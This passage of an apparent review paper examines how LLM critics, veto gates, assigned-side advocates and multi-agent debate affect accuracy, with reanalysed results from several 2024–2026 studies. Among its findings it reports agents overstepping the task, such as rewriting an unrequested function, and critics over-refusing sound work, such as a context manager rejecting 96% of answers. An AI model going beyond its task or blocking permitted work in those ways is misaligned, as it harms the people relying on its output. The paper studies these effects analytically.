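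Adversarial Review solved 18 more problems than the agent did without review. This gain would be statistically significant if Adversarial Review failed on fewer than about 30 problems that the unreviewed agent solved, but the paper does not give that number either. Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Only Adversarial Review had the agent write a plan and put it through the whole procedure before coding, so some of the gain may come from planning.

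Two examples show how raising concerns can help or hurt. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The unreviewed agent and MARS added code to restore the settings afterward, in changes of 45 and 50 lines, and both failed the tests. With Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The agent then removed the step that erased the settings, in a change of about 20 lines, and passed the tests.

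The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables in the astronomy library Astropy. The unreviewed agent added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the Adversarial Review run, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the matching read function separately. Nobody had requested a change to that function, but the critic did not object to the question, and the agent rewrote the read function too. The larger change failed the tests. Qiu and Gill suggest that a future critic should check whether a concern falls within the task, much as the revised prompt tells the critic to check whether a concern has evidence.

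### A critic that can veto actions

In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that intervenes while an agent is still working, whereas Adversarial Review examines finished work. The agent proposes one command at a time, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepts or rejects it. A rejected command never runs, and the agent gets the reason for the rejection.

On SWE-bench, this critic checks only for syntax errors and security problems. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools, it checks only for syntax errors and clear violations of the question's requirements, and it is prompted to approve by default. It does not assess whether the agent's approach is sensible, so it is closer to a neutral checker with a veto than to an adversarial critic.

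The full system has a second gate, the *context manager*, which keeps a summary of what the agent has established and can refuse a final answer that the evidence does not support. Vohra and colleagues ran the agent with neither component, with each one alone and with both, so the critic's effect can be measured with and without the context manager. The last column below is the result with both components minus the result with the context manager alone.

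| Agent and benchmark | Commands rejected by the critic alone | Effect of adding the critic alone | Commands rejected with the context manager present | Effect of adding the critic to the context manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, GAIA | 4.3% | +0.7 | 28.1% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench | 32.6% | +6.6 | 16.2% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GAIA | 0.2% | +1.2 | 2.2% | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench | 1.7% | +2.4 | 2.1% | +1.9 |
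| Claude Opus 4.5, GAIA | 0.1% | −2.2 | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 2.0% | +0.2 | 2.2% | +0.1 |

*Effects are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over three attempts per task.*

The clearest result is for Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the three agents, on SWE-bench. The critic stopped almost a third of the agent's commands, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.6%, with standard errors below one point. The stronger agents gained less or nothing. This fits the break-even formula, since a better agent leaves fewer errors to catch, but it also fits the simpler explanation that strong agents rarely write malformed commands. Vohra and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected commands were sound, so the veto rate does not measure how often the critic was right.

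The 2.2-point loss for Claude Opus on GAIA is more likely to be chance than damage by the critic. It occurred when the agent worked from its full raw history, without the context manager, and Vohra and colleagues describe the critic as hurting performance there. The critic rejected only one command in a thousand, and a typical run took about ten steps, so it would have intervened in roughly one typical run in a hundred. The loss amounts to 11 of 495 runs, or about two in a hundred. The standard errors on GAIA exceed three points, and a 3.0-point drop in another configuration was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20).

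The stronger evidence of harm concerns the context manager. When Claude Haiku filled this role for the stronger Opus agent on GAIA, one configuration refused 96% of final answers, and the full system scored 5.0 points below the agent alone (*p* = 0.02). With Opus in the role, refusals fell to 56% and the loss disappeared. Bad vetoes may not account for the whole loss, though, because the context manager's summary also replaces much of the agent's memory.

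Frequent vetoes did not reliably come with larger accuracy gains. For Qwen3-Coder, the context manager alone rejected more than 90% of final answers on both benchmarks, but accuracy rose by 4.9 points on GAIA and fell by 3.5 points on SWE-bench.

The checks also cost money. Adding the critic raised Qwen3-Coder's average cost on SWE-bench from $0.32 to $1.95 per run.

### The same reviewer as adviser and as critic

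None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling a reviewer to be adversarial. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its system uses a record of an agent's screenshots and actions to judge whether the agent completed a task on a phone or computer, such as taking a photo. One model picks out the key steps and another checks them. A reviewer then examines this analysis, and a judge gives the verdict.

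Li and colleagues ran the system without the reviewer, with a reviewer told to give constructive advice, and with one told to look for overlooked flaws. The underlying model stayed the same. The test set had 1,409 recorded attempts, 700 successful and 709 failed. Li and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the two rates used here follow:

| Reviewer | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts rejected | Accuracy |
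|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 12% | 86.9% |
| Adviser | 89% | 14% | 87.8% |
| Critic | 94% | 18% | 88.0% |

With the adviser changed into a critic, the system caught about 32 more failures but also rejected about 29 more successes, so accuracy barely changed. The adversarial wording mostly made the system more likely to reject. The decision threshold, *c*, fell from −0.07 to −0.30, while discrimination, *d′*, rose only from 2.33 to 2.46. Discrimination was slightly better with either version than with no reviewer (*d′* was 2.25 without one), but Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences.

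They chose the critic anyway because its verdicts serve as rewards for training other agents, and they consider it worse to reward a failure than to miss a success. That is sensible, but someone who needed both kinds of mistake to be equally rare would have little reason to prefer the critic over the adviser. The result comes from one benchmark and one model, but the contrast is unusually clean, and few studies of critics include it.

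### Controls and scorers

Many reports of successful critics compare the full system with a single unreviewed answer. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) made this comparison on 500 insurance applications. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended whether to insure a business, and another acted as a "skeptical internal reviewer" that checked each statement in the recommendation against the documents. The first copy then revised its recommendation once before a human underwriter made the decision.

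The critic appeared to help a great deal. Agreement with the experts' decisions rose from 92% to 96% (*p* = 0.003), with a gain of eight percentage points on complex cases but only one on simple cases. The share of cases with invented facts fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. With the critic, the system would have wrongly insured five risky businesses instead of 18.

The four-point gain was a net improvement of 20 cases. A rough estimate from the reported *p*-value is that revising in response to the critic corrected about 30 wrong decisions and made about 10 correct ones wrong.

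The control was a single pass with no critique or revision, and it used about half as many model calls. The experiment therefore shows that critique and revision together helped, but not whether the adversarial critic was the reason. A second pass with a plain instruction to check the recommendation against the documents might have removed many of the same invented facts.

Human experts did the scoring, which makes it stronger than in many such studies. They compared the decisions with reference answers they had set by consensus, which left little room for opinion. Counting invented facts requires more judgment, and Roy and Singh do not say whether the experts knew which system had written each recommendation. The 11.3% figure is also puzzling, because 11.3% of 500 cases is 56.5.

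Roy and Singh give the critic a "false positive rate" of 12%, which is the share of its objections that turned out to be baseless, not the share of correct recommendations that drew an objection. The critic objected in 45% of cases, or about 225. The unreviewed agent had made only about 40 wrong decisions, so it had already decided correctly in at least 185 of the cases with objections. Many of those objections may still have been useful, for instance by pointing out a missing source.

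*Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique* (Kalra and Gupta, 2026) used a better control but a much weaker scorer. Its system, AdversarialMAS, has a generator, a critic and a reviser, and runs three rounds of criticism and revision. One control was Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, also for three rounds. Since Llama 3.1 8B filled every role in both systems, the main difference was whether the criticism came from a separate role.

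A language model scored answers to 15 requests for business plans, research proposals and software designs. AdversarialMAS, which uses an independent critic, averaged 4.19 out of 5, and Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, averaged 4.13. A single unreviewed answer and a chain of cooperating agents with no critic both averaged 4.00. Kalra and Gupta conclude that an independent critic gives stronger feedback, but a gap of 0.06 on 15 requests is tiny, and Self-Refine scored higher on software designs, 4.40 to 4.30. Most of the apparent gain over a single answer came from criticism and revision of any kind.

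The scorer may not have been sensitive enough to tell the systems apart. It gave both the single answer and the chain of agents 4.00 in all three subject areas. Kalra and Gupta do not name the model that did the scoring, and no person checked its scores. On a second measure, which checked whether the expected sections and topics were present, the chain without a critic scored highest, at 0.72, compared with 0.70 for AdversarialMAS.

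The size of the result can depend on which model does the scoring. In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), two reviewers criticized technical documents written by a DeepSeek model, and another model settled the dispute when the writer rejected a suggestion. The full system improved on a single answer by 10.1% when DeepSeek did the scoring, but by only 2.7%, which was not statistically significant, when mimo-v2.5-pro did. Neither scorer was independent, because DeepSeek was the writer and mimo-v2.5-pro was one of the two reviewers. A reviewer may well score a document higher if it contains the changes that reviewer suggested.

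The full system cost seven times as much as a single answer, and its benefit depended heavily on the task. By DeepSeek's scores, a security audit improved by 27.6% and code by 20.8%, but an analysis of requirements got 7.5% worse. One reviewer had been told to challenge design decisions and suggest removals, and on that task it recommended cutting parts that the client needed. The completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document. Zhou and colleagues tested five tasks, five times each, which is too few to establish which kinds of work benefit. Still, the loss on requirements suggests that a critic can damage an output by removing correct material as well as by changing it.

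## Experiments with prosecutor, defender and devil's advocate roles

Some designers assign a critic a side before it reads anything. Besides the prosecutor, these fixed roles include a defender, which argues for the output, and a devil's advocate, which argues against whatever the other components conclude.

Systems usually assign a model one side because a model left to weigh both tends to argue only one well. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, makes this argument about models that grade code. A single judge is supposed to make both the favorable and the critical case before deciding, but Wahi argues that in practice it writes whichever is easier for it to produce, and the judges in the paper were consistently too generous. Separate roles ensure that both cases are made. For example, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes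 an essay-scoring system in which an Advocate may discuss only an essay's strengths and a Skeptic only its weaknesses, and neither may give a score.

A prosecutor with a fixed role objects to right and wrong outputs alike, so only the content of its objection can inform the judge. A judge that treats every objection as some reason for doubt will reject more outputs, both right and wrong, because its threshold for rejection is lower, without getting better at telling them apart.

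### A defense lawyer at each stage of a verdict

The most detailed test of a fixed role comes from criminal law. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) studies models that read a case description and predict the verdict. These models predict guilty verdicts too readily. Jeong and Lee blame the descriptions, which come from court judgments and largely repeat the prosecution's account. Their system, OBJECTION, adds a defense lawyer that acts as a critic of the model's guilty verdicts. The same language model plays both judge and lawyer.

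The system first extracts four elements from the description: who acted, against whom, what they did and what state of mind the facts suggest. It then follows the three stages that criminal courts use in countries such as Germany and South Korea:

1. Offense: does the conduct meet the legal definition of a crime?
2. Unlawfulness: did the accused have a justification, such as self-defense?
3. Culpability: can the accused be held responsible, given factors such as age or insanity?

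At each stage the judge gives a first opinion, the lawyer responds, and the judge, who is instructed to accept only points that fit the facts, decides again. A decision for the accused at any stage ends the case in acquittal. The lawyer can write "No Objection", so its role is less rigid than that of a prosecutor who must always object.

One of the real cases began with a quarrel over a card game. A 76-year-old man who had lost money came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and stabbed at him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice, and the man died. At the unlawfulness stage, the judge first decided that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife and that the restraint was excessive. The lawyer then pointed out facts already in the case that the judge had passed over: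 the man was still struggling and making death threats, and the restraint lasted ten minutes because the police took that long to arrive. The judge then accepted self-defense.

### Error rates on real cases

Jeong and Lee used three datasets. Two, based on the earlier CAIL and ELAM collections, contain artificial acquittals, which other researchers made by rewriting cases so that the accused should go free. Some are implausible, and a model can learn to spot them by their odd details. Jeong and Lee therefore built the third, Natural Innocent, from 3,412 real judgments by South Korean trial courts, of which 2,121 were acquittals.

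They compared OBJECTION with a baseline that uses the same model, the four elements and the three stages, but no lawyer. They also tested Debate-Feedback, an earlier system in which several copies of a model discuss the case without assigned sides. On the real cases, the results were:

| Model and method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Balanced accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
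| Qwen-2.5-7B, baseline | 84.5% | 10.0% | 53% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Debate-Feedback | 43.0% | 5.3% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% | 76% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, baseline | 36.7% | 45.1% | 59% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OBJECTION | 46.4% | 19.1% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, baseline | 90.2% | 1.2% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, OBJECTION | 29.9% | 36.1% | 67% | 0.9 |

*The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.*

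In the main result, with Qwen, false convictions fell from 84.49% of innocent defendants to 16.69%, while false acquittals rose from 9.99% of guilty defendants to 31.29%. The baseline had barely distinguished the two groups, so the system became better at telling them apart as well as much more likely to acquit. Debate-Feedback, which used no lawyer, reached the same balanced accuracy by convicting more of the innocent and acquitting fewer of the guilty.

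Gemma's balanced accuracy also rose, by 13 points, but its discrimination did not improve. Balanced accuracy is low when a system gives almost everyone the same verdict. Gemma's baseline convicted nearly all defendants, so a shift toward acquittal was bound to raise its score. With Llama, the shift was toward conviction, and OBJECTION convicted more innocent people than the baseline did, so a defense role does not guarantee a more lenient system.

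Most of the real acquittals rested on insufficient proof. A model that reads only a description of the alleged acts may be unable to judge the evidence for them. Even so, OBJECTION with Qwen acquitted 83% of the defendants whose real acquittals came at the offense stage, where lack of proof was the main ground. It is unclear what in the descriptions led the model to acquit.

Jeong and Lee report that OBJECTION significantly reduced false convictions in 20 of 27 comparisons with other methods. But these tests cover only innocent defendants, so a system that acquitted everyone would pass them.

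### Removing only the lawyer

The baseline may differ from OBJECTION in more than the lawyer, so the ablations provide cleaner evidence. Jeong and Lee ran these with Qwen on the two artificial datasets, but not on the real cases. In the table below, *c* is the threshold for acquittal, and the system acquits more readily when *c* is lower.

| Dataset and version | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Balanced accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
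|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAM, with lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 78% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| ELAM, lawyer removed | 38.8% | 2.0% | 80% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ELAM, neutral critic instead | 56.4% | 2.0% | 71% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| CAIL, with lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% | 78% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| CAIL, lawyer removed | 27.9% | 37.1% | 68% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| CAIL, neutral critic instead | 55.7% | 5.7% | 69% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| CAIL, baseline | 53.2% | 3.9% | 71% | 1.7 | 0.9 |

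*The last three columns are calculated from the published error rates.*

On ELAM, adding the lawyer lowered balanced accuracy from about 80% to 78%. It prevented about 16 wrongful convictions per 100 innocent defendants but led to about 20 more wrongful acquittals per 100 guilty ones. Discrimination between guilty and innocent defendants fell more sharply than the drop in accuracy suggests, because the lawyer also moved the threshold to the neutral point, where a given level of discrimination produces the highest balanced accuracy. By the usual signal detection formula, the version without a lawyer would have reached about 88% at a neutral threshold. This estimate is rough because the 2.0% rate appears to rest on only about five cases, and there is no simple way to adjust the threshold of a model that answers only "yes" or "no".

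The CAIL results are more favorable to the lawyer. Removing it raised both kinds of error, so there the lawyer did help the judge tell innocent from guilty. But compared with the baseline, which also has no lawyer, balanced accuracy rose from 71% to 78% while discrimination stayed the same, so a threshold shift could explain the whole gain. Jeong and Lee do not explain why the two versions without a lawyer behave so differently. Whether the lawyer appears to improve the system's judgment or only make it more lenient depends on which of them is used for comparison.

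Jeong and Lee interpret the ELAM ablation similarly. They describe the lawyer as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer" and say it changes the system's decision threshold.

The neutral critic checked whether the judge's reasoning was sound, without taking a side. With this critic, the system convicted 56.4% of innocent defendants on ELAM, which was worse than with no critic. Jeong and Lee conclude that a critic with no duty to raise doubts tends to approve the account it is given, a pattern similar to the false consensus seen in code review. This result is the strongest evidence here for assigning critics a side. If a judge is strongly biased toward one side, a neutral critic built on the same model may share that bias, whereas a critic assigned to the other side can offset it.

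### When a judge gives way to the lawyer

The lawyer's effect depends on how the judge responds to its arguments. Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a version of Qwen fine-tuned on artificial acquittals using other researchers' methods. On ELAM, this model wrongly acquitted 2.4% of guilty defendants by itself and 99.6% with the lawyer. On CAIL, it wrongly acquitted 98.9% with the lawyer. Jeong and Lee attribute this to the model having already learned to look for signs of innocence, which the lawyer's arguments supplied in every case. The same lawyer worked tolerably with the ordinary model, so a developer who tests a prosecutor or defender with one judge cannot assume that it will be safe with another.

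The surrounding structure mattered too. On ELAM, the system acquitted 62.4% of the guilty without the four extracted elements. Without the three stages, it acquitted 68.0% of the guilty and convicted 34.8% of the innocent, about as good as guessing. The lawyer's arguments swayed the judge too much when nothing confined them to a specific legal question.

Jeong and Lee also tried a lawyer with milder instructions. False conviction rates were higher than with the standard lawyer, at 31.1% on CAIL and 31.6% on ELAM. The paper does not give the false acquittal rates, but its F1 scores imply about 7% and 5%, which would make balanced accuracy about 81% and 82%. By that measure, the milder lawyer did better than the standard one on both artificial datasets. On the real cases, though, the system still convicted 58.8% of innocent defendants with the milder lawyer. The wording of a role can change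 how readily the system convicts, but the best wording differed between artificial and real cases.

Some of the wrongful acquittals had little to do with the lawyer's arguments. OBJECTION with Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants in the real cases, 370 of them at the offense stage. In roughly 68% of those 370, the judge's verdict was "no" even though it concluded in its reasoning that the conduct met the definition of the crime. The prompt has the judge give its verdict before its reasons, the same order that produced self-contradictory verdicts in Mahmud's hardware reviews. Reversing the order might prevent some of these acquittals, though Jeong and Lee did not test this.

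These contradictions were much rarer in the two larger commercial models they tried, but the lawyer also helped less. On real cases, OBJECTION lowered GPT-4.1-mini's false conviction rate only from 59.7% to 58.5%, while Debate-Feedback lowered it to 54.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 76.8% to 62.0%. GPT-4.1-mini improved much more on the artificial CAIL cases, where its rate fell from 40.4% to 21.4%. Jeong and Lee do not report false acquittals for either model, so we cannot tell whether the models got better at distinguishing guilty from innocent defendants. Both models are also much less capable than current frontier models.

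### Why accept more wrongful acquittals?

Jeong and Lee accept the extra acquittals deliberately. Criminal law gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, and they argue that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected. They also say that false convictions fell by much more than false acquittals rose. That is true when OBJECTION is compared with the baseline on the real cases with Qwen, but not in the ELAM ablation, where adding the lawyer increased false acquittals by more than it reduced false convictions.

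The trade-off also changes when most defendants are guilty. About 62% of the defendants in the real dataset were innocent, because Jeong and Lee set out to collect acquittals. If only 50 of 1,000 defendants were innocent, moving from the baseline to OBJECTION at Qwen's measured rates would cut wrongful convictions from 42 to 8 but raise wrongful acquittals from 95 to 297, more than doubling total errors. The system would free about six additional guilty people for each innocent person it spared. That ratio still satisfies the maxim, quoted in the paper, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Jeong and Lee propose OBJECTION only as an aid to legal professionals, not as a system that decides cases.

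### Whether models keep to their side

The argument so far depends on a model arguing the side it is told to argue. Dietrich tested this in *When Roles Fail* (2026) with a system that assesses political statements. One model must read each statement critically, another charitably and a third in a balanced way. Dietrich gave them 30 English statements with a fact-check of each, ran every role five times, and had Mistral Large classify which stance each response actually took.

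In the first test, the responses matched the assigned stance at these rates:

- Critical (Gemini 2.5 Flash): 80%
- Balanced (GPT-5.2): 89%
- Charitable (Claude Sonnet 4.6): 10%

The figure for the charitable role is partly due to the instructions, which said that fact-checks always take priority over the role. A revised prompt asked the model to look for a valid core or understandable intention even in a statement that the facts contradicted. Claude then kept to the role 39% of the time and Mistral Large 67%. When Claude failed, it often attacked the statement instead, while Mistral more often became neutral. The rates on 30 German statements were 48% for Claude and 68% for Mistral.

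Compliance depended heavily on whether the model thought the statement was accurate. Each advocate also scored the statement's factual quality, from −2 to +2:

| Advocate's own score | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no cases | no cases | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 31% | 78% |
| 0 | 51% | 58% | 0% |
| +1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| +2 | 100% | no cases | 0% |

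*Some cells are very small: Claude gave a score of +2 only four times, and Gemini gave 0 only twice. Gemini's figures come from a separate test of the critical role.*

Claude never defended a statement it had scored as distorted, and Gemini never kept attacking one it had scored at zero or above. Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its assigned role, and that better prompts can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

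The pattern in the table is too strong to dismiss, but the evidence for that conclusion has some weaknesses. The advocates assigned the factual scores, so a model that was criticizing a statement might have scored it lower for that reason. Mistral Large was both the classifier and one of the advocates, and it may have identified its own charitable style more easily than Claude's.

A model that abandons its role is a problem for a designer who wants both sides represented, but it can be useful to a judge. If a defender stops defending a claim only when the claim is false, its stopping is evidence against the claim. The judge can use that evidence only if it knows the defender was free to stop. A judge told to discount the prosecutor as biased by its role might wrongly do so even when the prosecutor has abandoned that role and is reporting what the fact-check found.

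The result also seems to conflict with the code reviews described earlier, in which models told to explain and repair faults invented them in correct functions. One difference is that Dietrich's advocates were given a fact-check, while the code reviewers had to work out for themselves whether the code was correct. A prosecutor may be less likely to invent faults when it has reliable evidence that the output is right.

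### Advocates that help to grade text

Designers have also used fixed roles to grade written answers, where there is often no test to run. In an early example, *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024), one agent plays devil's advocate and criticizes the other agents' arguments about a text's quality. The system outperformed the best earlier methods on two benchmarks for automatic graders, SummEval and TopicalChat. Kim, Kim and Yoon also found that the extent of the debate and the agent's persona affected the results. The improvement over earlier methods does not by itself show that the criticism was responsible, since a system with several agents also gets more than one attempt at the same judgment.

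The same difficulty affects *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, a more elaborate system by Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), which they presented at a conference in 2026. D3 decides which of two answers is better. Each answer has its own advocates, described in the prompt as "fierce", and a judge scores their arguments. A jury of five models, with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner, then reads the transcript and votes. In the version that uses less compute, three advocates per answer write arguments in parallel and the system merges them. In the other, one advocate per answer argues over several rounds.

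D3 gives both answers an advocate, which avoids the bias that a single advocate introduces. If advocates make every answer look better, both answers benefit, and the jury still has to choose one. The remaining risk is that the worse answer has the better advocate or is easier to defend persuasively.

With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, D3 agreed with human preferences on 85.1% of comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, or 86.3% with several rounds of argument. A single judge reached 72.5%, and ChatEval, an earlier system with several agents, 78.2%. An ablation of the cheaper version suggests where the gain came from:

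| Jury | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

The lone juror scored 72.5%, the same as the ordinary single judge, which had no advocates. If the juror read the advocates' arguments, they made no difference to its accuracy. If it did not, the table's larger juries introduce advocates and extra jurors at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. Harrasse and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the larger jury. They report no version that keeps the jury and removes the advocates, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that arguing fixed sides helped. The advantage over ChatEval shrank to 0.8 percentage points when Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

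Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that using several advocates per answer makes the better answer stand out more. They assume that arguments for the better answer already tend to score higher, which is what an adversarial system has to establish. In the proof, the judge counts only the highest-scoring argument on each side, whereas the actual system combines all three.

Wahi proposes a different way to keep persuasive arguments in check. The design, for grading code from 1 to 5, has four roles:

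1. An examiner lists facts about the code, such as which errors it handles and what the tests cover, without judging its quality.
2. An advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
3. A challenger argues for a low score.
4. An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list, gives its reasons and then sets the scores.

Some of the challenger's findings carry fixed penalties. For example, if the adjudicator confirms a critical resource leak, the robustness score cannot exceed 2. The advocate can dispute whether the leak exists, but not the penalty for it.

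This is only a proposal, and Wahi has not run the four roles together on the intended benchmark of 54 code directories and makes no claim about their accuracy. Wahi designed it because six rounds of rewriting a single judge's instructions had stopped producing improvements. The fixed penalties depend on the adjudicator, itself a language model, to confirm each finding correctly. If it accepts a false finding, the penalty turns a small mistake into a large one. Wahi also warns that the advocate and challenger could produce a well-argued transcript and the same lenient verdict as before.

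### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

The devil's advocate is an old idea for improving human decisions, and psychologists have compared assigned dissenters with sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments supposedly from other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed group members agreed with the participant. A third also agreed, disagreed sincerely, or disagreed because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both kinds of disagreement, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

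In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. According to a summary by Varol (2018), sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, while an appointed devil's advocate was little better than no dissenter.

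In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, who led this research, suggests a reason: people think harder when they face someone who truly disagrees with them, and they cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other. The groups with devil's advocates identified better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans. Both methods are formal kinds of dissent, so the study does not show how assigned dissent compares with sincere dissent.

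How far these findings apply to language models is uncertain. The human effect depends on what listeners believe about the speaker, and a generator may receive an objection without being told whether the critic was assigned its position. Researchers could adapt Nemeth's method to models by giving a judge identical objections, described either as an assigned role or as the reviewer's own conclusion. They could then measure whether the description changes the judge's discrimination or only its threshold.

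## Equal-cost comparisons and transcript studies

A system with a critic makes more model calls than a generator working alone, and extra calls can raise accuracy even without criticism. A developer who compares the full system with a single answer therefore can't tell whether any improvement came from the criticism or from the extra calls. A fairer comparison uses an *equal-cost baseline*, a simpler method that gets the same model and the same number of calls or tokens. Many experiments with critics lack one, including the tests of Adversarial Review.

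### How majority vote works

The usual baseline is *majority vote*, also called self-consistency. The system runs a model on the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and takes the most common one. The model generates each answer without access to the others.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers three times independently, all three answers are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With nine answers, the majority is right 73.3% of the time.

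Suppose a developer uses three calls for a generator, a critic and a revision, and the result is right 64% of the time. That is four percentage points better than a single answer but slightly worse than voting among three answers, so voting would have been a better use of the calls.

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over nine samples lowers its accuracy to 26.7%, and if it makes the same mistake every time, voting changes nothing. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

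A critic could in principle expose a mistake that most candidate answers share. If eight of nine versions of the averaging function fail to handle an empty list, a vote keeps the mistake, but a critic that quotes the request could expose it. Experiments have to show whether this happens often enough to justify the extra computation. Most equal-cost experiments have tested debate in which models revise their answers, rather than a dedicated critic.

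### Separating voting from communication

Answer-revising debate gives a system several answers and also lets the models communicate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effect of each separately. Five copies of a model answered each question, and a vote on these opening answers measured the effect of having several answers. The copies then read each other's answers and revised their own before a second vote. The difference between the two votes measured the effect of communication.

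| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

*Average accuracy on seven tests.*

Voting raised average accuracy by 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, and two rounds of debate then lowered it by 3.1 points for each model. The two-round debate took 15 calls per question, while the vote took five.

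The averages overstate how much communication hurt Qwen. The whole difference came from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on average, and debate was slightly ahead on four. For Llama, voting was ahead on five of the seven tests.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which represents each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same weights and, for each one, adds 1 to that answer's weight. On average, three of the five are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the agent still answers correctly 60% of the time.

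In a single debate, the five answers may be mostly right or mostly wrong, and the group may drift either way. Averaged over many debates, these drifts cancel out. If *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, its expected value given everyone's beliefs in the previous round is *p*ₜ₋₁, which makes it a *martingale*. This result holds only if each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

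The agents in the proof only count answers and never examine the reasons for them, so the proof does not show that criticism is useless. An answer backed by a correct argument has no more influence than a wrong guess, whereas a critic is supposed to make good reasons count for more. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version of this, in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was about 83%, well above the 76.9% from voting. Real systems cannot use this method because it requires knowing which answers are right. When agents instead favored the previous round's majority answer, debate accuracy rose to about 76% at best, just short of voting.

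In a second theorem, Choi and colleagues prove that voting becomes almost certain to pick the right answer as the number of votes grows, provided that the right answer is the model's most likely one. With four options and a ten-point lead for the right answer, the general bound applies only above 400 votes, so they give a separate result for small groups.

### A comparison across 23 models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate and voting using the same number of answers for each. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. The paper tested 23 open-weight models on 100 problems per task. Most of the models were small, because a model that already solves nearly every problem leaves debate little to improve.

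| Task | Single agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

On tasks with room for improvement, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points. Compared with taking nine votes, debate showed no statistically significant difference on the first three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense (*p* = 0.011).

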